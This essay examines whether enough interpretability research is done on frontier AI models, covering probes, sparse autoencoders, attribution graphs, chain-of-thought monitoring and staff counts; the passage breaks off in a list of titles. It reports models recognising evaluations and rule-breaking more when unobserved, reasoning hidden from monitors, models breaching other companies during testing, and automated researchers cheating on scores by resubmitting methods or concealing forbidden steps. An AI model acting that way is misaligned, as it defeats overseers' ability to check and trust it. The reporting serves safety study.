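# Is enough interpretability research being done on frontier AI models, and what would a shortfall cost?

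## What interpretability research is and what would count as enough

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of AI models by examining their internal workings. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify a model's internal parts and how they interact to produce behaviour. Several large AI companies have teams for this work, as do universities, nonprofits and a few specialised firms. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, since a developer who could see why a model acts as it does might find a dangerous tendency before it causes harm. Researchers disagree about whether the field does enough of this work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "enough" means.

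*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines "explain" in terms of practical use. On this definition, people understand how a network makes decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. A plausible account of the mechanisms is not enough if nobody can use it for such a goal.

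### Why the code does not explain the behaviour

If a tax program applies the wrong rate, a programmer can find the line of code that contains the rate, but a language model has no such line. Its developers write code for a general structure and a training procedure, and training then adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Everything the model has learned is in these unlabeled parameters, not in the code. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeats the researcher Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built".

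Training can also produce methods that no programmer would choose. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves. Researchers worked out the model's method only after it was trained.

Nearly all frontier models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Some layers move information between token positions. Others process the information at each position with large collections of simple units called neurons. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses the final layer's output to choose the next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process. Training sets the model's parameters, which then stay fixed, but the activations change with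 every input. Anyone who has the model can record all of its activations, but it is hard to work out what they represent.

One example can illustrate all the methods. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have stored the whole answer from a similar sentence in its training text, or it may get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Both explanations fit this output, but they lead to different predictions about a small town that no such sentence mentioned.

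### Features and probes

Looking for the concept "Texas" in a single neuron mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. They model a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and each concept as a direction in that space. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so many concepts can share the same neurons with little interference. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presents both ideas, that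 concepts are directions and that they share neurons in this way, as hypotheses. Much of the field's toolkit depends on them.

A probe is the simplest tool for finding a concept. The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which describes simple classifiers trained on each layer of a network. To probe for Texas, a researcher would collect a few thousand sentences that mention a city, label each city as Texan or not, run the sentences through the model and record the activations *h* at one layer. The researcher then fits

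ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are numbers that the probe learns and g turns the result into a prediction. The model itself does not change. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the activations at that layer contain the information. If it does badly, then according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, either the information is missing or the probe is too simple to extract it.

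Probe results are easy to overinterpret. A powerful enough probe can work out almost any property of the input on its own, so a high score may reflect the probe's own learning. The usual remedy is a control, such as the same probe trained on random labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has already seen a benchmark, states the consensus that accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control and that a failed probe is weak evidence that the property is absent. Probes also find correlations, so "Texas" might be readable from the activations and still play no part in producing "Austin". Researchers also have to know what to look for, which is a handicap when the worry is a flaw nobody has thought of. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that the method is mainly useful to people who already expect a certain property to matter.

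### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that finds candidate features without a list of concepts to start from. It trains on a large stock of recorded activations while, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) specifies, the language model stays frozen. Its encoder converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of feature activations f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original:

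x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in activation space, and b is a constant. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left-hand term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalizes having many features active at once. The constant λ sets their relative weight. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each f by the length of its direction, so that the network can't lower the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening the direction to compensate. The result is an approximation of each activation pattern that uses only a few features.

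After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders for discovery, counts a feature as interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Templeton and colleagues trained an autoencoder with about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 of them on average were active on any one token. One feature responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in pictures as well as text, and weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. Researchers disagree about whether such features are better than simpler tools at catching real problems.

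### Circuits: from Dallas to Austin

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how the model gets from one feature to the next. A circuit is a group of internal parts that interact to carry out one step of the computation. Sharkey and colleagues divide the search for circuits into decomposing the network, describing what the parts do, and testing the description. Lindsey and colleagues did all three for the Dallas sentence.

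The researchers decomposed the model with a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. While an autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in the model, the transcoder imitates what the neurons compute between points, so researchers can trace how one feature influences another. They used this stand-in model to calculate an attribution graph, which maps the features active on one prompt and the strength of the links between them. They removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

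In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features strengthen "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" strengthen a group of features that push the model towards naming some capital. The "Texas" features and this group together strengthen features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses the two-step path and a shortcut in parallel.

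Because the graph describes a stand-in model, the researchers then tested it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, "Texas" activity fell, the capital-naming group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, the model produced words that were not capitals. In the most telling test, they took "California" features from a matching sentence about Oakland. When they turned "Texas" down and "California" up, the model completed the Dallas sentence with "Sacramento". This swap showed that the model was using "Texas", whereas a probe could only have located it.

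The researchers chose this example because it was a success, and they report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the finding has held up elsewhere. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, built 100 questions of the same form for Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model (anyone can download and examine its parameters). The intermediate place was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. A second language model did the grouping and found the intermediate place in 97 cases. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less probable, and amplifying it made the answer more probable. Each graph cost about five cents to annotate, while a person may need one to two hours. On arithmetic questions, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known structure, so the savings do not yet extend much beyond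 easy cases.

### White-box and black-box methods

The methods described so far are white-box methods, which use the model's internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and written outputs. A black-box tester could ask Claude which state Dallas is in and then try fifty other cities. Correct answers would make rote memory less likely, but would not show whether "Texas" had any part in the original answer.

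Asking a model to describe its own method does not reliably reveal how it reached an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the standard school method of carrying the 1. Researchers found that it instead used two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining the last digit.

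The most important black-box method for current systems is reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why this text can be informative. Within a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. A long enough chain of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text, which by default is in language people can follow. Models may also write out reasoning when they do not need to, but training could remove this tendency.

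The argument doesn't apply to short reasoning. Claude got from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a single pass through its layers, and wrote "Austin" without ever writing "Texas". Korbak and colleagues accept that harmful reasoning could likewise stay in the activations while the visible text looks innocent. The text can also be misleading. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but Anthropic's researchers found no trace of it with their tools.

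Changes in design may widen this gap. Jeremy Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* (2026) describes a technique that sends tokens through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything, so some steps never become text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Whatever the cause, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that misbehaviour is harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than from its predecessor's, and concludes that auditors also need other techniques. White-box methods are the natural candidates if they work.

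### Three standards of "enough"

A shortfall is the difference between the research done and the amount a stated standard requires. People who warn of a shortfall often don't say which standard they are using, and three are in use.

Under a fixed-target standard, research is sufficient if the tools can do a stated job by a stated date. Amodei announced such a target for Anthropic, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Whether research meets this standard depends largely on the job chosen. A probe that flags one known kind of misconduct is a modest target. At the other extreme is "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this an ambitious dream.

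The evidence for this standard comes from trials with a known answer, such as auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. These trials give a detection rate and a false alarm rate, and a forecaster must then judge whether both will be good enough by the date. Without a detection rate, a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no flaw. Lindsey and colleagues concede that if their method found no problem in a model, this should change estimates of the danger only modestly, because the method could easily have missed it.

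Under the **keeping pace** standard, understanding must grow at least as fast as capability, which is the idea behind Amodei's description of a race between the two. Meeting it has to be shown with measurements over time, taken on each new generation of frontier models. Results on old or small models count for little, so the Gemma experiment, though tidy, cannot show that anyone is keeping up. Understanding and capability also have no common unit, but one workable convention is to repeat the same test on every generation and see whether the score holds. If auditors find half of the planted flaws each time, they have kept pace, though half may be far below any worthwhile fixed target.

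Under the **best use** standard, there is a shortfall if one more researcher or dollar would do more good in interpretability than in other safety work. Anthropic describes its interpretability research as one of the riskiest and potentially most rewarding parts of a portfolio that also includes real-time monitoring and work on model character. The evidence has to be about what the next researcher would add, because a field that has achieved a great deal may still gain little from one more. This standard is the hardest to apply and the most dependent on judgement, because it also requires valuing different kinds of safety work on one scale.

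A hypothetical example shows how the standards can lead to different conclusions. Suppose 100 researchers give the field a 30% chance of building a reliable detector of deception by 2030, and the detector would prevent a particular disaster. A second group of 100 would raise the chance to 45%, and a third to 52.5%, each adding half as much as the one before. Suppose also that adding 100 people to other safety work would raise the chance of preventing the same disaster by 12 percentage points.

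When the field has 100 researchers, the next hundred should join it, because they would contribute 15 points there and 12 elsewhere. Once the field has doubled, the next hundred should go elsewhere, because they would contribute only 7.5 points in interpretability. The doubling brings the fixed target closer and removes the case for further growth on the best-use standard, even though the detector will probably still miss its date. This result assumes diminishing returns. If a field is so small that newcomers make everyone else more productive, for instance by building shared tools, doubling it could strengthen the case for the next recruit.

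## The argument that research is falling behind the models

Most warnings of a shortfall are about timing. The best known came in April 2025 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that researchers would probably learn to inspect AI models properly, but only after the most powerful models had arrived. Some of his premises have held up better than others.

### Amodei's premises

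Amodei starts by claiming that many of the risks of AI come from the models' opacity. Developers who don't know a model's mechanisms can't predict when it might deceive people, so they can neither rule deception out nor show that the danger is real. He wrote that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power outside artificial experiments, because nobody could catch a model planning to do so. Opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent. People discover jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, only by trying them. If developers could see the model's internals, they might block jailbreaks systematically. Opacity also rules out some commercial uses, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

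Some of these problems depend on opacity more than others. The mortgage lender's difficulty would disappear if someone could explain the model. But a model that knows how to make a biological weapon would still be dangerous if researchers understood it perfectly, particularly if anyone could download it. The premise is most convincing for deception, because testers can't trust a deceptive model's outward behaviour as evidence.

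Amodei then predicts that researchers will build an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, correct it through further training, and scan it again. But he says they should hesitate to train a production model directly on the scan results, since the scan would then stop being an independent check. If the field stays on its 2025 trajectory, he would "bet strongly" on having such a tool within 5 to 10 years.

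Powerful AI may arrive before interpretability research is ready for it. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. To speed up interpretability research, he urged scientists to join the field and asked other companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to give it more resources. He also asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices and to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, so that democracies would have a lead they could partly spend on safety.

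Amodei's dates leave a gap of at least two years and four months, from the end of 2027 to April 2030, and at most about nine years. Even in the most favourable case, the field would have to fit five years of research into 32 months to finish on time, working almost twice as fast. Amodei does not estimate how much more people and money would speed it up, but he gives reasons to expect some effect. Recent results had opened many directions at once, and much of the work needs little computing power. He also argues that partial progress would still be useful, since each advance helps people find more problems.

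The forecast about powerful AI has become a little vaguer. In a summary of an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei* page, the host writes that Amodei thinks the country of geniuses is "just a few years away." But there is little doubt that models are becoming more capable. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

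### Progress towards the 2027 goal

Anthropic's goal is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This sounds very similar to the MRI, which Amodei would bet on only for 2030 or later, so the goal is better read as an ambition than as a forecast. It is also vague, because Amodei gave no list of problems or detection rate, and "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year. Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it has met or dropped the goal.

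The field struggled around the time he wrote. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), a commentator's guide to the field, methods that had worked on deliberately simple models failed on real ones in 2024 and 2025. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all. Researchers gave up on finding a single technique that would explain everything and tried a wider range of tools. The commentator now finds the field exciting again.

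One of the newer tools has already helped check a frontier model before release. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) describes Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English. One module writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to rebuild them from that description alone. Anthropic trains the two together, rewarding them when the rebuilt activations match the originals. The idea is that if the second module can recover the activations, the description must contain the important information.

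Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. The model refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the translated activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test. In most of the evaluations, the model almost never wrote that it recognised one.

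This is real progress, because the audit found something about a current model that the model's written reasoning had not shown. It is still far from the stated goal. The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild activations, which doesn't guarantee that every phrase in them is true. The audit also covered only one property, test recognition, and nobody knew the right answer in advance, so it cannot show how often the tool misses something.

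### Whether reliability is enough

Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher at Princeton, disputes the premise of this argument. He told VentureBeat that interpretability is valuable but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. He warns against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people can't use or regulate a system responsibly unless they fully understand its internals. People judge most technologies by whether they work reliably under real conditions. Many effective safeguards, such as filters that check a model's answers before users see them, don't require anyone to understand the model's internals.

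Science offers a precedent for relying on opaque systems. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when the person responsible for it cannot follow its steps from input to output in time to act (Schliesser, 2026, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*). Some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result by running huge numbers of random trials, fit this description, but physicists used them anyway, as a Crooked Timber post (2026) points out.

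But unlike a simulation, a language model may behave differently when someone is checking it. The Decoder also describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Covert rule-breaking increased when they removed the models' remarks about being in a test and fell when they inserted such remarks. A good record in testing may therefore partly reflect the models' awareness of the tests. Such a record is good evidence only about similar conditions, and one relevant condition is whether the model believes it is being tested. Testers can't easily observe that belief from outside when the model doesn't write it down.

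Kapoor's objection still narrows what Amodei can claim. An answer filter can block dangerous instructions whatever the model's motives, and checking whether a model recognizes a test requires far less than full transparency. Kapoor also distinguishes a model's capability from its power, which depends on the access to the outside world that people give it. The events of 2026 support both men to some extent. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that models had breached other companies during testing. Better containment might have prevented the breaches without anyone understanding the models. But the companies testing those models already put a good deal of effort into containment, so a developer would be unwise to depend on it alone.

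### Whether models are becoming more opaque

Amodei describes opacity as a problem that researchers are gradually solving. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in the journal *Science* in 2026 that the problem may be growing. They are concerned that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. They also see AI systems getting better at modelling people's fears and need for belonging while people understand the systems less. Pettersen (2026) adds in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, an essay on their article, that systems tuned for engagement or approval may gradually weaken people's curiosity and scepticism.

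Of the changes, AI-designed AI would most increase the amount of research needed. Developers today choose a model's general structure. If AI systems make more of these choices, researchers will also have to work out the structure, and tools made for one design may not work on the next. The same amount of research would then explain less each year. The other changes affect how much explanation people ask for and whether they would notice if the explanations stopped.

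Horvitz and West wrote a short editorial rather than an empirical study, so it can be cited for the direction of these changes but not for their speed. They conclude, much as Amodei does, that without sustained work to keep AI intelligible, people may come to depend on systems they can neither understand nor guide.

### Who has a reason to pay

Companies may fund too little interpretability research because a company that develops and publishes a good method pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors and the public. Suppose a method would cost $30 million and save each of five developers $10 million in accidents. Together they would save $50 million, but no single developer would pay $30 million to save $10 million. The public would also benefit from safer models, which makes the method even more worthwhile but gives no company a further reason to fund it.

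Amodei replies that companies can profit from interpretability. He said Anthropic would try to use it commercially for a "unique advantage", particularly in industries that value explanations, and told competitors who disliked this to invest more. In the example, a developer that expected the method to bring in $25 million of extra business would now gain $35 million in total, so it would pay for the research. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic took part in a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company whose product Ember finds concepts inside models and lets customers adjust them.

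The profit motive supports some interpretability research better than the rest. A bank will pay to explain why it refused a loan, and a designer may pay for Goodfire's demonstration tool, which lets users paint concepts onto a canvas to control a generated image. Neither purchase does much to fund research into whether a frontier model is deceptive. Companies also have a reason to keep their results private, because an advantage lasts only while competitors lack the method, and private results don't make other developers' models safer.

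In autumn 2026, Anthropic removed parts of an outside review of its progress before the review was published. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The removed material concerned the speed of AI development, but companies would presumably also withhold interpretability results that help them build better models. So companies have reasons to fund interpretability, but weaker reasons to fund the parts that matter most for safety and to share what they learn.

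### Measuring the race

Published measurements exist only for the capability side of Amodei's race. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for a report that Anthropic edited. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. He adds that the acceleration is clear only when the figures include models Anthropic has not released. From the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single sudden jump in an otherwise steady pace.

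Interpretability has no agreed measure of progress over time to compare with this. Counting the features researchers have found would not provide one, because different teams mapping the same model reported different results, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The evidence supports the claim that capability is speeding up, but nobody can show whether understanding is keeping pace or falling behind. The lack of a measurement is itself a failing for a developer that has promised to keep pace.

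Suppose a reliable detector needs five more years of work at the present speed, and the models that need it are two years away. The detector will be three years late. If capability research doubles its speed and interpretability research does not, the models arrive in one year and the detector is four years late. If both double their speed, the detector takes two and a half years and is 18 months late. Equal acceleration shortens the dangerous period, but the models still arrive first. For the detector to arrive in time, interpretability research has to speed up more than capability research does, or developers have to delay the models.

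### Time gained by delay

In 2025 Amodei doubted that even companies within democratic countries could slow model development together, and compared fighting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic would postpone pre-training, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

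The postponement is at least six weeks, about 5% of the smallest gap in Amodei's 2025 dates. At the pace METR estimated, it is worth even less. A developer that stopped completely for six weeks and then worked at double speed for six would get as far as one that worked at the old speed for all twelve, and Anthropic is not stopping completely. Six weeks matter more in competition. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He wants democracies to stay ahead, which also limits how much delay he would accept. In 2025 he had hoped that export controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it for interpretability.

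How people use the time matters as much as its length. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and is now moving more than 100 others. They will work on alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human values and intentions), security, monitoring and safeguards. Interpretability can contribute to some of this work, but it will get only part of the extra effort. Anthropic also plans secure computing clusters and repairs to internal systems, neither of which will explain any model's behaviour.

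Anthropic's other measure affects the race more directly. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that improves future models' capabilities. Staff can use the model for security, alignment and safety work as soon as the company clears it for internal use, so interpretability researchers could have the best available assistant for up to two weeks before capability researchers get it. Capability research continues in the meantime with people and older models, so interpretability research gains less than two weeks of progress per model.

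Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every three months, a 90-day wait would give its safety research a considerable advantage by keeping its capability research one generation behind. As a voluntary rule at one company, the wait would mostly give competitors time to catch up. Amodei's own reason for wanting a law is that one company's failure to follow safety standards could put the public at risk, even if most developers followed them. Investors did not seem alarmed by the postponement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although a single day's price movement can have many causes.

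### AI systems as interpretability researchers

A head start with the newest model is useful only if AI systems can do the research. They already do some of the routine work. Amodei says Anthropic uses AI to label the features it finds, and another AI system has annotated attribution graphs for a few cents each. Devising and testing their own methods would be harder.

The best recent evidence comes from a neighbouring field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Five copies worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and sent it to a separate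 program for scoring. The copies shared results and built on each other's code.

For each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and the optimum is a perfect score. The researchers then combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if there is no improvement on any one benchmark. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero, so the automated researchers could not succeed by neglecting one test. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

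The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on benchmarks the automated researchers had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processor that trained the models, while the human researchers earned $150.

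The comparison favours the AI systems because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Their result is still strong evidence that AI systems can search through methods cheaply when a program can score the outcome.

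Interpretability differs in that respect. Chen and colleagues chose their ten behaviours partly because public benchmarks already existed for them. They contrast these behaviours with alignment problems that people find hard to supervise, such as discovering what a model knows but does not reveal, which is close to what interpretability researchers hope to do. People judging an automated researcher's work on such problems could miss its mistakes. Even with clear scores and a second AI system inspecting the code, 2.4% of the 1,601 runs involved cheating. Some automated researchers resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others concealed a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data.

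Automation also helps capability research. METR's researchers believe that AI is responsible for much of Anthropic's faster progress, and capability research has plenty of automatic scores to optimize. Interpretability would need comparable tests to gain more from automation than capability research does. It would probably need several for each kind of problem, because Chen and colleagues found that improving a single benchmark did not produce a fix that worked elsewhere. Auditing games are a start because their answers are known, but without many more such tests, automated researchers could produce explanations much faster than anyone could check them.

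## Counting the people, money and computing power

To judge whether there is a shortfall, we need to know how much interpretability research is being done now. Frontier developers do not routinely publish this figure, so outsiders estimate it from staff pages, publications and company filings. The most detailed count of people is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which covers about 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research. According to its entries, roughly a fifth of that workforce works on interpretability, but other defensible assumptions give shares ranging from a tenth to more than a third.

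### How to count researchers

McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on technical AI safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. This excludes a researcher who spends two days a week on interpretability and three on making models faster. Ten such people do as much interpretability work as four full-time researchers, or four full-time equivalents (FTEs). McAleese acknowledges that he may have missed many part-timers at large companies.

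He then listed organisations, using an AI research tool to find candidates and visiting their websites himself. He estimated each one's staff from its team page, its LinkedIn profile and the people associated with its publications. He calls each final number an "intuitive guess".

McAleese's first version counted 620 active FTEs. A reader noticed that it listed Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese deleted one row and changed the other to 30, which lowered the total to 604. The correction did not change the interpretability figures.

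His last step was to give each organisation a single category. Ten have the label "interpretability":

| Organisation | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |
| **Total** | **122** |

Dividing 122 by 604 gives 20%. The figures for Anthropic and Goodfire are both guesses, and together they make up 69 of the 122, or more than half.

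### How far the result can move

Giving each organisation one category overcounts interpretability researchers in some places and undercounts them in others. Anthropic also works on monitoring and model character, so some of its 40 safety researchers probably do something other than interpretability. Google DeepMind's 30 are all under "miscellaneous", including the interpretability team that McAleese used as his example. He put all 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute under evaluations, so the total also excludes any interpretability work they do.

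The list is probably also too short. One reader, a technical safety researcher at a university, objected that many academics work on safety without calling it that or joining a safety organisation. The only Chinese entry among the technical groups is a team of ten at Peking University. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

One reader argued that McAleese may be undercounting today's field by 50% to 100% if he keeps finding people he had missed, because his new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, and his new estimate for that year is more than 100. But McAleese had also changed his method. The old model started each organisation with one employee and added staff steadily, while the new one gives it its present staff from the year it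 was founded. That change alone raises the figures for past years, so the revisions are weaker evidence of missing people than they seem.

Varying one assumption at a time shows which errors matter most:

| Assumption | Interpretability FTEs | All technical safety FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's categories are right | 122 | 604 | 20% |
| Anthropic's 40 all do other safety work | 82 | 604 | 14% |
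| Google DeepMind's 30 all do interpretability | 152 | 604 | 25% |
| He missed 302 people, none in interpretability | 122 | 906 | 13% |
| He missed 604 people, none in interpretability | 122 | 1,208 | 10% |
| He missed 604 people, half in interpretability | 424 | 1,208 | 35% |

The duplicated row hardly matters, because the share is still 20% with the old total of 620. People missing from the count matter a great deal, and the kind of work they do matters most. If they do the same mix of work as the people he found, the share stays at 20% however many he missed, though the number of interpretability researchers could double.

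A second, independent list would give a better idea of how many groups McAleese's list is missing. Suppose another person finds 15 interpretability groups, and six of them are among McAleese's ten. McAleese's list then contains 40% of the groups on the second list, which suggests that it contains about 40% of all groups. If ten groups are 40%, there are about 25 in total. This estimate would be too low if both people tended to miss the same groups, as two people who read only English would probably miss the same Chinese institutes.

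### Bringing the count up to date

McAleese does not appear to have published a 2026 edition. He calculated that the number of technical safety staff had been growing by 21% a year, and a rough projection for one more year at that rate gives about 730 people, including 148 in interpretability. His model counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010, which he agrees is probably too many for the early years. Overcounting those years would make the growth look slower than it was.

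Interpretability may also have grown faster than the rest of the field. Organisations founded in 2024 employ 57 of the 122 researchers, or nearly half. Some of these researchers presumably worked on interpretability elsewhere before, but the data can't show how many.

A reader of the count suggested that capability research was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If it grew by 35% and safety research by 21%, the ratio of safety to capability researchers would fall by more than a quarter in three years. The reader's figure is a poor measure of research because it relied partly on AI companies' total staff, which includes salespeople and lawyers.

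Comparisons with other fields don't help much either. McAleese notes that the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, while one person discovered the law of gravitation. He thinks a few thousand people can make progress on a major technical problem, citing the Human Genome Project's roughly 3,000 researchers. He got these numbers from ChatGPT, and even accurate ones would be weak evidence of how many researchers this problem needs.

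### Why a staff transfer is not a count

Anthropic transferred more than 100 employees to safety projects in November 2026, but Mathur does not break them down by type of work. McAleese's table lists 40 people working on interpretability at Anthropic, a figure that is more than a year old. With 100 transfers, that total would still be 40 if none of them work on interpretability, 65 if a quarter do, and 140 if all do.

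The boundaries between types of safety work are also unclear. An engineer who trains a probe to detect misconduct is doing monitoring and perhaps interpretability. Someone who fixes a security flaw in an internal system is doing neither, although the company may describe both jobs as safety work.

The result also depends on how long the transfer lasts. A hundred people who move for six weeks add about 12 FTEs over a year. An FTE count also doesn't distinguish newcomers from specialists. According to Mathur, the dozens of employees who moved earlier came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), pre-training and inference (running the finished model). Their practical knowledge of large models should be useful, but some of them would need time to learn interpretability methods.

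Total headcount is no better as a denominator, because it covers everyone at the company, not just researchers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi gives a staff of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. McAleese's 40 is less than 1% of that, but the two figures are a year apart.

### Counting papers

Publications offer a measure that does not depend on staff pages, but the result depends heavily on the search words. Consider the main titles of six works in the field:

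- *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*
- *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*
- *Scaling Monosemanticity*
- *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*
- *Probing Classifiers*
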